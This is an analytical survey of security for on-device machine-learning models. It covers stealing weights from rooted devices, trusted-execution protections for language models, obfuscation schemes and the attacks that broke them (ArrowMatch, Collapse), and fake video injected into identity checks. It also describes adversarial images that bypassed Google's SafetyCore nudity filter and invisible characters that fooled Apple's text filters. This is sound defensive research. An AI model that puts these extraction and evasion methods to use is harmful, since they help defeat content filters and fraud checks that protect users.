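File size is a poor guide to a model's value. The median model that Xu and colleagues extracted was only 1.6 MB. One of the models Sun and colleagues took from memory was 160 KB, but an app with 300 million downloads used it to check whether a live person was in front of the camera.

Sun and colleagues estimated that stealing a model could save a competitor $772,040 in development costs. This included $725,000 for a year's salary for five engineers and $9,000 for labelling 750,000 images. Five engineers for a year seems more than many small models would need. The price of a licence is probably a better guide to a model's value, since customers paid it. One supplier of face-recognition software charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for unlimited offline use.

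A thief may be able to avoid that fee without extracting the model. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different companies' apps used the same licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies. They suspect that many of these uses were illegal. App developers often left the licence file unprotected in the package, so copying it would have been easier than decrypting the model.

A copy is worth less to a competitor if the model is a lightly modified version of a public one. Huang and colleagues describe research that matched models in Android apps to public models with very similar structures and weights. A competitor could download the public model for free, so the theft would add only the developer's changes. Those changes may still be valuable if they depended on data that is hard to collect, such as photographs of identity cards.

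A copy that no competitor would pay for could still help someone who wants to fool the model. For example, a burglar could use a copy of a person detector to test ways of avoiding detection. An attacker may not need the exact weights. In one study that Huang and colleagues cite, researchers used similar public models to design attacks that worked on 38 of 53 Android apps. But an exact copy is a better model to test against.

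## Do encryption and secure hardware protect the model from root?

Even if a stored model is encrypted, an attacker with root can usually read the decrypted weights from memory while the model runs. Protection therefore depends on where the device keeps the key and the decrypted weights. If the main operating system can access both, encryption only delays an attacker with root.

In *LoREnc*, Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the complete model out of memory. They removed a small but important part of an image generator's weights, so that a stolen copy produced pictures without recognisable structure. Encrypted add-ons restored the missing part, using keys kept in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The phone used for testing had only enough memory to run one block of the network, and the method added 0.22% to that block's running time.

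But the researchers exclude key theft from their analysis. The device needs those keys for every inference, and if it uses them in ordinary memory, root could presumably copy them. A thief could also repair most of the damage to the model by retraining it. Removing the weights cut a score for how well pictures matched their descriptions from 0.267 to 0.118. Retraining on 100,000 samples raised it to 0.231, recovering about three-quarters of the loss.

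A stronger approach is to keep the key and the decrypted weights inside the TEE at all times.

### Running the whole model in a TEE

*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this with large language models on an Arm development board. It uses TrustZone, Arm's TEE, which runs a small operating system in a secure part of the chip, separate from Linux. The encrypted model file is kept in normal storage along with its key, which is encrypted with a second key that only the secure operating system can use. The secure system gives the model key only to the program that runs the model. An attacker with root can copy the file but can't decrypt it, and the hardware blocks any attempt to read the weights from secure memory.

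Memory was the first difficulty. The largest model tested, a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights, takes up about 8 GB, and phones have at most 24 GB. Reserving that much permanently would leave too little for other apps. Reserving it only when needed is slow, because TrustZone protects unbroken stretches of memory and Linux must first move other data out of the way. In a simple version of the design, these preparations delayed the model's first token (a word or piece of a word) by 11.6 seconds. Freeing the memory took up to 4.2 seconds and decryption only 0.9.

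The researchers hid much of this delay by using the fixed order of a network's layers. The device starts computing the first layer while it is still loading and decrypting later ones. If it has memory to spare afterwards, it keeps the early layers in secure memory for the next request.

The neural accelerator was harder to share. The model needs it, since reading a 512-token prompt took 164 seconds on the main processor and the accelerator made that stage 12.5 times faster. Other apps need it too. Its Linux driver has roughly 60,000 lines of code, and moving all of them into the TEE would give attackers many more places to look for flaws. Wang, Shi and colleagues therefore left scheduling and power management in Linux and wrote a driver of about 1,000 lines for the TEE. When a secure job reaches the front of the queue, the small driver does the following:

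1. It blocks Linux from the accelerator's controls.
2. It waits for any ordinary job to finish.
3. It gives the accelerator access to secure memory and starts the job.

The order matters because an ordinary job still running when the accelerator gained access to secure memory could copy the weights out. The small driver also numbers its jobs, so a compromised Linux can't repeat or reorder them.

This design protects the weights even if the attacker controls Linux completely. It relies on the hardware, the secure operating system, the small driver and the program that runs the model, and secure boot checks the software. The researchers don't claim protection against physical attacks on memory, attacks on the cryptography, or side channels, which are clues such as timing or power use that reveal something about a computation. They also exclude attacks that only stop the model from running,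 since those don't reveal the weights.

The measured cost depends heavily on the comparison.

| TZ-LLM compared with | Time to first token | Speed after that |
|---|---|---|
| An unprotected model that loads from storage for each request | 5.2% to 28.3% longer | 1.3% to 4.9% slower |
| An unprotected model already in memory | An overhead of up to 8.5 times, but only 13.0% to 18.9% for 512-token prompts | 1.3% to 4.9% slower |
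| A simple TEE version without the accelerator | 76.1% to 90.9% shorter | 0.9% to 23.2% faster |

Wang, Shi and colleagues consider the second comparison unrealistic because a phone can't spare the memory. It still matters for someone who asks several short questions in a row, because they would wait noticeably longer with the protected model unless the device had kept many of the model's weights in secure memory.

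*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) calls it impractical to run an entire state-of-the-art language model in a TEE. That is probably true of the largest models, but TZ-LLM shows that it is practical for models of the sizes people might run on a phone. *ASGARD* describes another way to bring the accelerator inside the protected area, using virtualization (running several isolated systems on one computer), and reports almost no added running time.

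### A simpler design for small models

Secure operating systems lack much of what ordinary programs need, so developers usually have to rewrite their software for each TEE. In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (October 2026), researchers instead compiled the model to WebAssembly, a portable program format, and put a small program in the TEE to run it.

The company distributing the model burns a secret into the chip's write-once fuses, which only the trusted execution environment (TEE) can read. The TEE uses this secret to derive the decryption key, checks the model's signature, decrypts the model and runs it. After set-up, the device needs no internet connection.

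The researchers report an overhead of 22% compared with an application adapted to the TEE by hand, and 6% more inference latency for unaltered AI models. The design runs only on the main processor, and it can't spread the work over several cores because the secure operating system allows each program only one thread. The model conversion tool supports only about half of the operations in ONNX, the model format they used. Their demonstration recognised handwritten digits.

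These limits would rule out a large language model but perhaps not a camera's person detector. The Fraunhofer detector described earlier needs less than 1 MB of working memory, so it is hardly affected by the memory shortage that motivates much of the research on language models. For a camera manufacturer with a suitable chip, adapting the software may be a bigger obstacle than speed.

### Keeping only some layers in the TEE

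Many researchers have tried to save time by protecting only part of the model. DarkneTZ, an early example, placed selected layers in TrustZone. According to Oesch and colleagues, this made it harder to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, but left the other layers exposed. Slalom sent the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary accelerator and checked that the results were correct, but this didn't hide the weights from the accelerator.

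In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues say such designs aim to force a thief to use a black-box attack, which relies only on the model's answers and is slower and less accurate than copying the weights. They found that partial protection often fell short of this aim. Developers usually start from a public model and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on their own data, so an attacker who has the public model already knows roughly what the protected layers contain.

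Their own system, TEESlice, separates the public and private parts before training and keeps the private part in the TEE, so the developer has to train the model differently. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) narrows the protected part further, to only those private parts that would help a thief most.

### Rearranging the weights without changing the answer

Other designs put all the large layers outside the TEE but disguise their weights first. They rely on the fact that different sets of weights can compute the same thing. Oesch and colleagues give the algebra for two layers:

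h = ReLU(Wx + b)

z = Vh + c

Here, x is the input, W and V are matrices (tables of weights), and b and c are lists of constants. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The disguised version uses:

W′ = DPW, b′ = DPb, V′ = VPᵀD⁻¹

P is a permutation matrix, which changes the order of the rows. D is a diagonal matrix, which multiplies each row by its own positive number. Pᵀ and D⁻¹ undo these two changes. The first layer now gives:

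h′ = ReLU(DPWx + DPb) = ReLU(DP(Wx + b)) = DP · ReLU(Wx + b) = DPh

DP can move outside ReLU because reordering numbers doesn't change which of them are negative, and multiplying by a positive number doesn't change their signs. The second layer then cancels the disguise:

V′h′ + c = VPᵀD⁻¹DPh + c = Vh + c

For example, suppose W has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 1.1), and the constants are zero. Swapping the rows, then multiplying the new first row by 3 and the new second row by 2, gives (0.3, 3.3) and (1.8, 0.2). For the input (1, 1), the original layer produces 1.0 and 1.2, and the disguised one produces 3.6 and 2.0. If the next layer multiplies the original numbers by 5 and 10 and adds the results, it gets 5 + 12 = 17. The disguised version of that next layer has the weights 10/3 and 5/2, so it gets 12 + 5 = 17.

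The equality is exact in theory, but rounding and quantization can disturb it. The scaling also doesn't work with some common alternatives to ReLU, such as GELU and sigmoid.

The disguise also doesn't stop an attacker who gets both layers from copying the network, because the disguised network works just as well as the original. Oesch and colleagues discuss it instead as a way to make a device harder to study through its power use. If the device changes its disguise often, the attacker can't average many measurements of the same numbers.

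To prevent copying, a design must keep the undoing step in the TEE. The accelerator would get only W′ and return 3.6 and 2.0, and the TEE would turn these back into 1.0 and 1.2 before continuing. Reordering and dividing the results takes the TEE far less work than multiplying by the whole matrix. In a layer with 768 rows and columns, it takes less than a hundredth of the work.

### How ArrowMatch undoes the disguise

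In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) broke five of these schemes with an attack called ArrowMatch. The attack treats each list of weights as an arrow with a direction and a length. Reordering or stretching the arrows doesn't change their direction. Fine-tuning a public model into a private one barely changes it either, because the private model needs to keep most of what the public one learned.

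An attacker can therefore compare directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two arrows that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

Suppose the private weights in the example came from a public model with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The attacker sees only the disguised rows and compares each with both public rows.

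| Disguised row | Similarity to public row (1, 0) | Similarity to public row (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 3.3) | 0.091 | 0.996 |
| (1.8, 0.2) | 0.994 | 0.110 |

The first disguised row clearly belongs with the second public row, and the second with the first, so the attacker knows that the scheme swapped them. The multipliers 3 and 2 don't affect any of these figures.

The attacker still doesn't know the right lengths. A good first guess is the length of the matching public row, and scaling (0.3, 3.3) to that length gives about (0.09, 1.00). The true private row is (0.1, 1.1), so the guess has the right direction but is about 10% too short. To correct the lengths, the attacker trains the copy on examples labelled by the protected model, amounting to less than 1% of the original training data.

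In real models, each list has hundreds of numbers (the paper uses columns, not rows), and the matches are even clearer than in the example. Wang, Dong and colleagues measured distance as 1 minus the similarity. On average, a private arrow was only 0.0006 from its public parent but 0.80 from the next closest. The attack put at least 99.98% of the arrows back in the right place in every test for which they report this figure.

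The researchers tested the attack on versions of BERT and GPT-2, which process text, and ViT, which classifies images. On CIFAR-100, a standard image test, the attacker's copy of a ViT model protected by a scheme called ShadowNet was right 89.5% of the time. An attacker with the unprotected weights reached 92.8%, and one who could only query the model reached 44.1%. ShadowNet therefore did little to prevent the theft.

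ArrowMatch compares a private model with the public model it was fine-tuned from, so it doesn't work on a small detector that a manufacturer trains from scratch. Developers who fine-tune a public model could train the private weights to differ more from the public ones. One of the five schemes, TSQP, did this, but making the weights different enough to hide the match would have reduced accuracy too much.

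### ArrowCloak and the search for a better disguise

Wang, Dong and colleagues also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak. It changes the direction of each private arrow by adding a different multiple of one secret arrow, and the TEE later subtracts the effect from the result. On a desktop computer with SGX, Intel's TEE, one inference with the largest GPT-2 model took 6.4 seconds with ArrowCloak, compared with 23.3 seconds when the whole model ran inside the TEE. ArrowMatch did only slightly better against ArrowCloak than an attacker limited to querying the model.

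Wang, Dong and colleagues argued that recovering the weights amounted to solving "learning with errors", a mathematical problem hard enough to be the basis of many cryptographic systems. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) showed that this argument was wrong. To prove that breaking ArrowCloak is as hard as solving that problem, Wang, Dong and colleagues needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve the problem. They had shown only that ArrowCloak could be written in a similar form.

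That mistake alone didn't make ArrowCloak breakable, but Liu and colleagues broke it as well. Every disguised arrow contains some of the same secret arrow, so its direction stands out when the attacker analyses the whole matrix. Their attack estimates that direction, removes it and matches what remains to the public model. It recovered at least 99.92% of the matches without querying the protected model. The copied classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs.

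Using more secret arrows helped somewhat. In one test, agreement with the original fell from 95.53% with 64 arrows to 48.05% with 512. But the attack still matched nearly all the weights, and each extra arrow gives the TEE more to store and calculate.

### What the September 2026 study adds

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, looked for a weakness that many schemes share. They found that the weight transformations in seven published schemes used only four operations: reordering columns, scaling them, changing a few scattered weights, and adding a mask built from a few secret directions. Any efficient combination of the four can be written as:

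disguised weights = (W + S + L)DP

Here, S contains the scattered changes and L contains the mask. As before, D scales and P reorders. The Collapse attack targets this general form.

Collapse exploits a precaution common to many schemes, which regularly change the secret values that mask the private weights so that an attacker can't gradually learn a fixed mask. The weights themselves stay the same, so each change gives an attacker with root another view of them. By aligning four or more views, Collapse can separate the mask from the weights. It then uses the public model and a small amount of task data to finish the copy.

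Attackers' copies of models protected by ArrowCloak were almost as accurate as if the weights had not been disguised. Across ten combinations of model and task, these copies averaged 90.33% accuracy, compared with 91.11% for attackers who had the real weights and 62.51% for those who could only query the model.

Collapse worked equally well against LoRO, a design that had been attractive for its speed. *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) reported a latency of 1.49×, compared with 112× for running everything in a TEE. The 112× figure is far higher than TZ-LLM's overhead, which suggests that the overhead of running a whole model in a TEE varies widely with the hardware, the model and whether the TEE can use an accelerator.

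Zhou and colleagues proposed a new defence that mixes the rows and the columns, with about the same overhead as ArrowCloak. Against it, Collapse did about as well on average as a query-only attacker, though in one test its copy was still right 67% of the time, compared with 51% for the query-only attacker. The researchers didn't adapt Collapse to the new defence, and ArrowCloak had also held up against the attack it was designed to stop. They say they aren't claiming general security.

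### Amulet and MirageNet

Zhou and colleagues didn't test two other recent designs. The first, *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), keeps the whole model outside the TEE in disguised form. The TEE disguises the input, the accelerator runs every layer, and the TEE recovers the final answer. Each inference takes two exchanges with the TEE, while many earlier designs needed exchanges for every layer.

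Amulet multiplies weight matrices by random matrices on both sides, so each disguised row is a mixture of many original rows. ArrowMatch's simple comparison of directions probably wouldn't work on such mixtures. Mao and colleagues give a proof that the disguised model reveals nothing about the original weights. If the proof and its assumptions are sound, it is much better evidence of security than surviving a few known attacks. ArrowCloak's history is still a good reason for others to check it. Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model and was eight to nine times faster than running everything in the TEE.

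*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) proposes splitting each convolution filter (a small grid of weights) in an image model into a part of its own and parts it shares with other filters, then adding decoys and shuffling the order. The TEE keeps the instructions for combining the results.

The evidence for MirageNet is weaker. Its abstract claims a 16% reduction in overhead, followed by a leftover drafting note to replace the figure with the real one. The efficient version may also have a flaw. It subtracts the same combination of shared parts from every filter in a layer, so an attacker can cancel out that combination by subtracting one disguised filter from another. The shuffling and decoys would still hinder the attacker, but Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak by exploiting a similar shared mask.

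In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues propose a new scheme and say that existing ones are either secure but slow or fast but insecure. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 mostly support this. A manufacturer that needs to keep a fine-tuned model secret from its customers would do better to run the whole model in a TEE, if the device is capable of it, than to rely on light obfuscation.

### Checking the device before releasing the model

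A manufacturer can also use attestation to withhold the model from devices it doesn't trust. Attestation gives a remote party cryptographic evidence of which software a device is running. In Amulet, the TEE sends the company's server a signed report about its state. If the server accepts the report, the device downloads the encrypted model and the TEE receives the key over a protected connection. A device that fails the check may still get the encrypted file, but it never receives the key.

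This requires an internet connection at least once, and some designs need one every time the model starts. The October 2026 WebAssembly design avoids this by putting the secret in fuses, which suits a camera that has to restart during an internet outage. But the company can then no longer refuse the key to a device it has come to distrust.

Attestation should detect an attacker who replaces the operating system, but it might miss one who gets root through a flaw in the approved operating system, because the software that the device measured at start-up hasn't changed. In that case, the TEE itself must protect the weights from root. Oesch and colleagues add that an attestation report on the main processor is no evidence about an accelerator attached to it.

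Google has used a cruder check for Gemini Nano, its language model for phones, based on whether the phone's bootloader is locked. A locked bootloader starts only an approved operating system, and owners who want root often begin by unlocking it. In October 2025, Android Authority's *Google confirms* (2025) quoted a warning in Google's developer instructions that the interface for summarising text with Gemini Nano did not support phones with unlocked bootloaders, and that an app on such a phone would get an error message. Google may have changed the rule since then, and the warning covered only this interface, although the article's headline refers to local Gemini features in general.

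Google gave no reason in its warning. Android Authority presumed that phone makers use such restrictions to limit what an attacker can learn, and noted that Sony had disabled some camera processing on unlocked phones about a decade earlier. The check makes it harder for owners to experiment with the model through the official interface, but it is not encryption and wouldn't by itself protect a model file already on the phone. It also wouldn't stop an attacker who got root through a software flaw and left the bootloader locked.

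Attestation can also cover the model. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes a way to hide a signature in a language model's intermediate results and have the TEE check for it. The check is meant to catch someone who replaces the approved model, not someone who copies it.

### Flaws in the TEE and side channels

A TEE protects the weights only if its own software is sound. TZ-LLM added only about 100 lines of code to a secure operating system of about 17,000, which is far smaller than Linux. But it also put llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, and a cryptography library inside the TEE. Llama.cpp handles prompts from the untrusted side and has access to the decrypted weights, so a serious bug in it could expose them, though the design would still protect other programs in the TEE.

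Even without a bug, Linux can see how much secure memory the model requests for each group of weights in TZ-LLM and how long each accelerator job takes. Wang, Shi and colleagues think this might reveal the model's structure but not its weights. They knew of no public report of anyone stealing an on-device language model's weights through a side channel. That is reassuring, but few such models have run in TEEs, which may also explain the lack of reports.

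Protection against side channels can add substantial overhead. One method, called masking, splits each secret number into random pieces so that no single measurement reveals it. Oesch and colleagues cite a hardware design in which masking increased a combined measure of chip area and delay by a factor of 4.7 to 5.4.

An attacker with physical possession of the device might also recover decrypted weights from its memory chips soon after cutting the power, because TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory. This is known as a cold-boot attack, and it doesn't require root.

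### Making the processor miscalculate

Attackers can also break a TEE by causing hardware faults. Processors let software adjust their speed and voltage to save power, and extreme settings can make them miscalculate. CLKSCREW used these controls to break TrustZone, and Plundervolt used them to break SGX. Neither attack needs laboratory equipment, and an attacker who controls the operating system may also control these settings.

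Both attacks show that the separation between the two parts of a chip can fail even when the software in the TEE has no bugs. Oesch and colleagues treat the attacks as historical results on specific processors, so they don't show that a current phone or camera is vulnerable. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* excludes fault attacks, so a manufacturer that adopted the paper's design would need separate evidence that its chip resists them.

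### Copying the model by asking it questions

Even a perfect TEE has to return the model's answers, and an attacker can train an imitation model on them. Root access can make this easier because the attacker can feed images directly to the model, as the Wyze researchers did, instead of holding pictures up to the camera. Most TEE designs for protecting weights leave this attack out of scope. They are usually meant to ensure that an attacker who controls the device learns no more than someone who can only send queries.

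The query-only results give a rough idea of how much protection that is. With a public parent model and labels for no more than 1% of the training data, Zhou and colleagues' query-only attacker averaged 62.51% accuracy, compared with 91.11% for an attacker with the real weights. An attacker who owned the device could query the model for months and would probably get a better copy.

The manufacturer can at least reduce what each answer reveals. In Amulet, the TEE returns only the final label, not the confidence score. A camera could do the same by comparing the score with the alert threshold inside the TEE, so that an attacker with root access would learn only whether the detector had found a person.

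## How can an attacker manipulate what a model sees?

A model in a perfect trusted execution environment (TEE) still gives the wrong answer if it receives the wrong picture. Input manipulation means changing or replacing the data a model receives so that its output changes. An attacker with root on the victim's device can alter the data between the sensor and the model. An attacker without that access can copy the same model from another device, use the copy to design an input that causes a wrong output, and show or send that input to the victim's device.

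Replacing the data takes no knowledge of machine learning, but designing a misleading input usually takes some.

### Replacing the camera's frames

A burglar with root access to a home camera can record the empty porch in advance and feed those frames to the person detector during the break-in. The detector then correctly reports nobody in those frames. Its weights haven't changed, so a check of the model file would find nothing wrong.

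What the owner sees depends on where the burglar swaps the frames. If the burglar swaps them in the camera's driver, the false frames also go to the live view and the saved video, though the owner might notice that the light on the porch never changes. If the burglar changes only the detector's copy, as the Wyze researchers did to test their own images, the owner gets no alert but can still see the burglar in the app.

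Oesch and colleagues point out that even when a protected chip performs inference correctly, an attacker may still be able to tamper with the data beforehand or the results afterwards, so the protection has to cover the whole path from input to output.

Root also lets an attacker feed a model inputs that no sensor would produce. When Agyemang and colleagues multiplied the inputs of one of Apple's battery-charging models by ten, 52% of its answers changed. This result matters mainly when the attacker already controls software on the phone, because a stranger can't send a phone false battery data in a text message.

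### Changing the preprocessing

An attacker can also leave the original frame alone and change how the device prepares it for the model. *Beyond the Model* (Sang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 394 Android apps and found three common preparation steps: resizing the image, rotating it by a multiple of 90 degrees, and dividing its colour values by 255.

An attacker can easily corrupt each preprocessing step. If the attacker turns an image sideways, a model trained on upright faces may miss the face in it. Dividing pixel values by 255 turns a brightness of 128 into about 0.5. If the attacker changes the divisor to 2,550, the result is about 0.05, and the model receives an almost black picture.

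Sang and colleagues changed the rotation and the image dimensions. They collected 517 apps with models in Google's TensorFlow Lite format, of which 320 used ML Kit, Google's set of ready-made AI tools. They inserted their code into 261 of the 320, or 81.56%. This figure measures only how often they could insert the code, although their summary describes it as the share of apps they could successfully attack. They show the effect on two apps. The wrong rotation stopped one from detecting faces and the other from separating a person from the background. In a separate test, larger image dimensions slowed face detection.

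The researchers carried out the attack without root by modifying the apps, and they assumed that victims would download the altered versions from unofficial app stores. In their survey of AI on phones, Huang and colleagues consider such repackaging impractical and detectable once the app is installed. An attacker with root could avoid repackaging by changing the genuine app's memory while it runs.

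### Feeding false video to a face check

The clearest evidence of criminals replacing camera frames comes from identity fraud, where they do it on their own phones. Banks and other companies often have to verify new customers remotely, a process known as KYC ("know your customer"). According to the World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026), this commonly involves automatically checking an identity document and comparing it with a live image of the customer's face. The face-matching model may run on a company's servers, but the customer's phone supplies the video.

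Many services look for signs of a live person, so a fraudster who holds a photograph up to the phone may be caught. An injection attack bypasses the lens by using a virtual camera, which is software that imitates a physical one. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes fraudsters who either play a prepared picture or video of the victim or film themselves while software swaps in the victim's face in real time.

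Tax fraudsters in Shanghai used prepared videos to pass a government facial recognition check. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that the group bought personal information and high-definition photographs on the black market, then used an app to turn the photographs into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. One suspect said that they had used a special phone and hijacked its camera. During the check, the camera didn't start and the government's system received the video instead. The group's shell company could then issue fake tax invoices.

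MITRE includes the case in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Prompt Risk DB's copy of the entry, *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, reports that the attackers bought customised low-end phones and obtained a virtual camera app and modified versions of Android. Someone who installs their own version of Android controls the operating system from the start, so they don't need to find a flaw that gives them root access.

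AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, says that the fraudsters collected $77 million. The newspaper gives a similar figure, 500 million yuan (US$76.2 million), but as the value of the fake invoices, so the fraudsters probably made much less.

Other people have since packaged the method for sale. Slides from *The Living Dead*, a talk at the 2023 Black Hat security conference, show a phone with a modified operating system and software offered for $250. *This Android toolkit feeds fake selfies to KYC systems* (Okunytė, August 2026) reports that researchers at the news site Cybernews found a newer Android toolkit. According to ID Tech Wire's *Researchers detail an Android toolkit that feeds fake video* (2026), it runs on rooted phones and accepts photographs, recorded video or a remotely controlled stream. It can also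 fake a phone's hardware signatures, location and security profile. ID Tech Wire explains that the false video looks like an ordinary camera capture because the toolkit works at the device level, not inside the verification app.

iPhones aren't exempt. In September 2025, iProov (2025), a company that sells face verification, described a tool that sends fake video from a computer into the video stream of a compromised iPhone.

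It's hard to tell how common these attacks are. The Cybernews researchers found no evidence of widespread use of the Android toolkit. Index.vn's *Biometric authentication no longer secure*, a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, quotes Sergiy Yakymchuk, head of the security firm Talsec, as saying his team had worked on about 30 cases of virtual-camera attacks in the past year, compared with fewer than 10 in 2023. He also said criminals once had only to crack the app but now have to interfere with the operating system. If that is generally true, better-protected apps have made root access more useful to fraudsters.

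Fake faces are plentiful. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026) describes a criminal network in Qingdao that made more than 50,000 face videos to get past facial recognition. The case shows the scale of the trade more clearly than how buyers got the videos into the checks.

ATLAS also has a more recent injection case. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that iProov's security team combined face-swapping tools with virtual camera software and passed an identity check in a test environment. iProov (2025) describes MITRE's publication as "independent, third-party validation" of the weakness, but iProov ran the exercise and sells a product meant to prevent such attacks.

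### Detecting injected video

*Virtual camera detection* proposes that services look for signs of a virtual camera, and reports that its method works well against virtual camera software. Detection may be harder on a rooted phone, because the fraudster can also change what the phone reports about its camera.

The Cybernews researchers recommend that the server issue a different liveness challenge each time, such as asking the customer to turn their head in a random direction. This should defeat a video made in advance, but it's less likely to stop a live face swap, because the fraudster can turn their own head. InsiderPH's *New EU benchmark targets AI threats to KYC systems* reports the argument that AI-generated faces can now reproduce the movements many of these checks rely on.

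Another recommended check uses a hardware nonce, a number that the server uses only once. If a key inside the phone's secure hardware signs the nonce, the server gets evidence that the reply is new and comes from that hardware. A signed nonce is harder to fake than a device name or location. But a genuine phone can still send a false picture, so the check helps only if it also covers the phone's software state or the path from the camera.

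InsiderPH names CEN 18099 as the European standard for testing identity checks against injection attacks. Buyers can compare products better with such a standard than with vendors' own demonstrations. To judge the risk from a rooted phone, a buyer would still need to know whether the testers took control of the operating system or only used an ordinary virtual camera app.

### Calculating a misleading input

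An attacker without root on the victim's device has to use the device's normal inputs, such as the camera or incoming messages. If they have copied the model from another unit, they have white-box access and can calculate which changes to make to those inputs.

Suppose a model gives an input x the score s, and the attacker wants to lower it. The gradient of the score, written ∇s, is a list with one number for each feature of the input, such as the brightness of one pixel. Each number gives the rate at which the score rises as that feature increases. The attacker moves every feature a small distance ε in the direction that lowers the score:

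x′ = x − ε · sign(∇s)

"Sign" replaces each number in the gradient with +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative. For example, a model with three features might multiply them by the weights 2, −1 and 0.5, add the results, and report a person if the total is above zero. For a linear model like this one, the gradient is the list of weights. To lower the total with ε = 0.2, the attacker therefore lowers the first and third features by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2.

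| Feature | Weight | Original value | Original contribution | New value | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Score | | | 0.6 | | −0.1 |

The score falls by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.7. This brings it below zero, so the model no longer detects a person.

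A change of 0.2 would be obvious in a picture, but pictures have many more features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. If each had a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, changing every feature by only 0.001 would move the score by about 1.5, because the attacker's changes all push it in the same direction. Random noise of the same size would typically move it by about 0.004, because most of the changes would cancel out.

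*Enhancing TinyML Security* (Shah, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this formula called the fast gradient sign method. This version adds the step instead of subtracting it because it measures the model's error, which the attacker wants to increase.

In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so one large step may fail to fool the model. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. It also pulls back any feature that has moved further from its original value than the attacker allows.

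### SafetyCore

In *Breaking SafetyCore* (September 2025), Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine used projected gradient descent to attack SafetyCore, a Google service for Android that detects sensitive content such as nudity. Google Messages has used the service, introduced in November 2024, to blur sensitive pictures and show a warning. The model runs on the phone so that users' pictures don't have to go to a server.

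The researchers took the model from a Pixel 6 running Android 15. It accepted a 224-by-224 colour image and returned four scores. When they tested it with various pictures, explicit ones pushed some of the scores above 0.5, while harmless ones didn't. This helped them work out what the model had learned to do and which error to increase. They then converted the model into a form that let them calculate gradients.

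Researchers altered three harmless pictures until the copied model classified them as explicit. When they sent the pictures to an Android phone, Google Messages blurred all three.

This is good evidence that an attack designed on a copy can work in the finished product. However, wrongly blurring a harmless picture is mostly a nuisance, and a harasser would instead want an explicit picture to get through unblurred. Guyomard and colleagues say the same method does this, but for ethical reasons they don't show an example. They are probably right, since the attacker only has to reverse the goal of the calculation. But three pictures are too few to support their conclusion that attackers could "fully bypass the filtering capabilities, regardless of the input".

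The conditions also favoured the attack. The pictures were already the size the model expected, and the researchers saved them in a format that kept every pixel value, because JPEG compression would have removed part of the change. An app that compressed incoming pictures before checking them might weaken the attack, although an attacker who knew this could try to design a change that survives compression.

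Developers can include adversarial examples in a model's training so that it learns to resist them. Guyomard and colleagues note that this often makes the model perform worse overall and doesn't fully remove the threat.

### Invisible characters in text messages

Agyemang and colleagues fooled Apple's text-message filters without calculating a gradient. They inserted zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, between the letters of a message. The message looks the same to a person, but the model receives a different sequence of characters.

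The filter for Indian English, which separates promotional messages from transactional ones such as receipts, correctly classified all 20 messages in the researchers' test set. Adding the invisible characters changed its classification of 13 of them (65%), and replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic letters that look the same changed half. Invisible characters changed the US English filter's classification of 14 of 20 messages, but that test used the researchers' substitute for a missing part of Apple's software.

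Twenty messages is a small sample, so even if the researchers had chosen them at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. Some of the 13 changes would also work against a spammer. The study's accuracy figures imply that half the messages were promotional and half transactional, so at least three of the changes must have turned a transactional message into a promotional one.

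Apple includes the Indian English filter in its public firmware, so a spammer could test messages on a private copy and send only those that pass. They wouldn't need root access to any phone to do this.

Many scammers wouldn't need invisible characters. Even without them, Apple's filters classified eight or nine out of ten phishing messages written by the researchers as transactional. The researchers looked at the models' labels but didn't test which folder the messages would end up in.

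Agyemang and colleagues suggest removing invisible characters before the text reaches the model. This seems easy and sensible, but they didn't test it. Lookalike letters would need a separate detector.

A stranger chooses what to write in a text message, so Huang and colleagues' point that users normally control a phone model's inputs doesn't apply to these filters.

### Does one stolen model endanger a whole fleet?

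The cross-node attack described earlier relies on other devices making the same mistakes as the copied model. This assumption is well supported when the devices run the same model and receive exactly the same data. Agyemang and colleagues tested three copies of the Indian English filter, taken from an iPhone image, an iPad image and their test device, and found that all three gave identical outputs for the altered messages.

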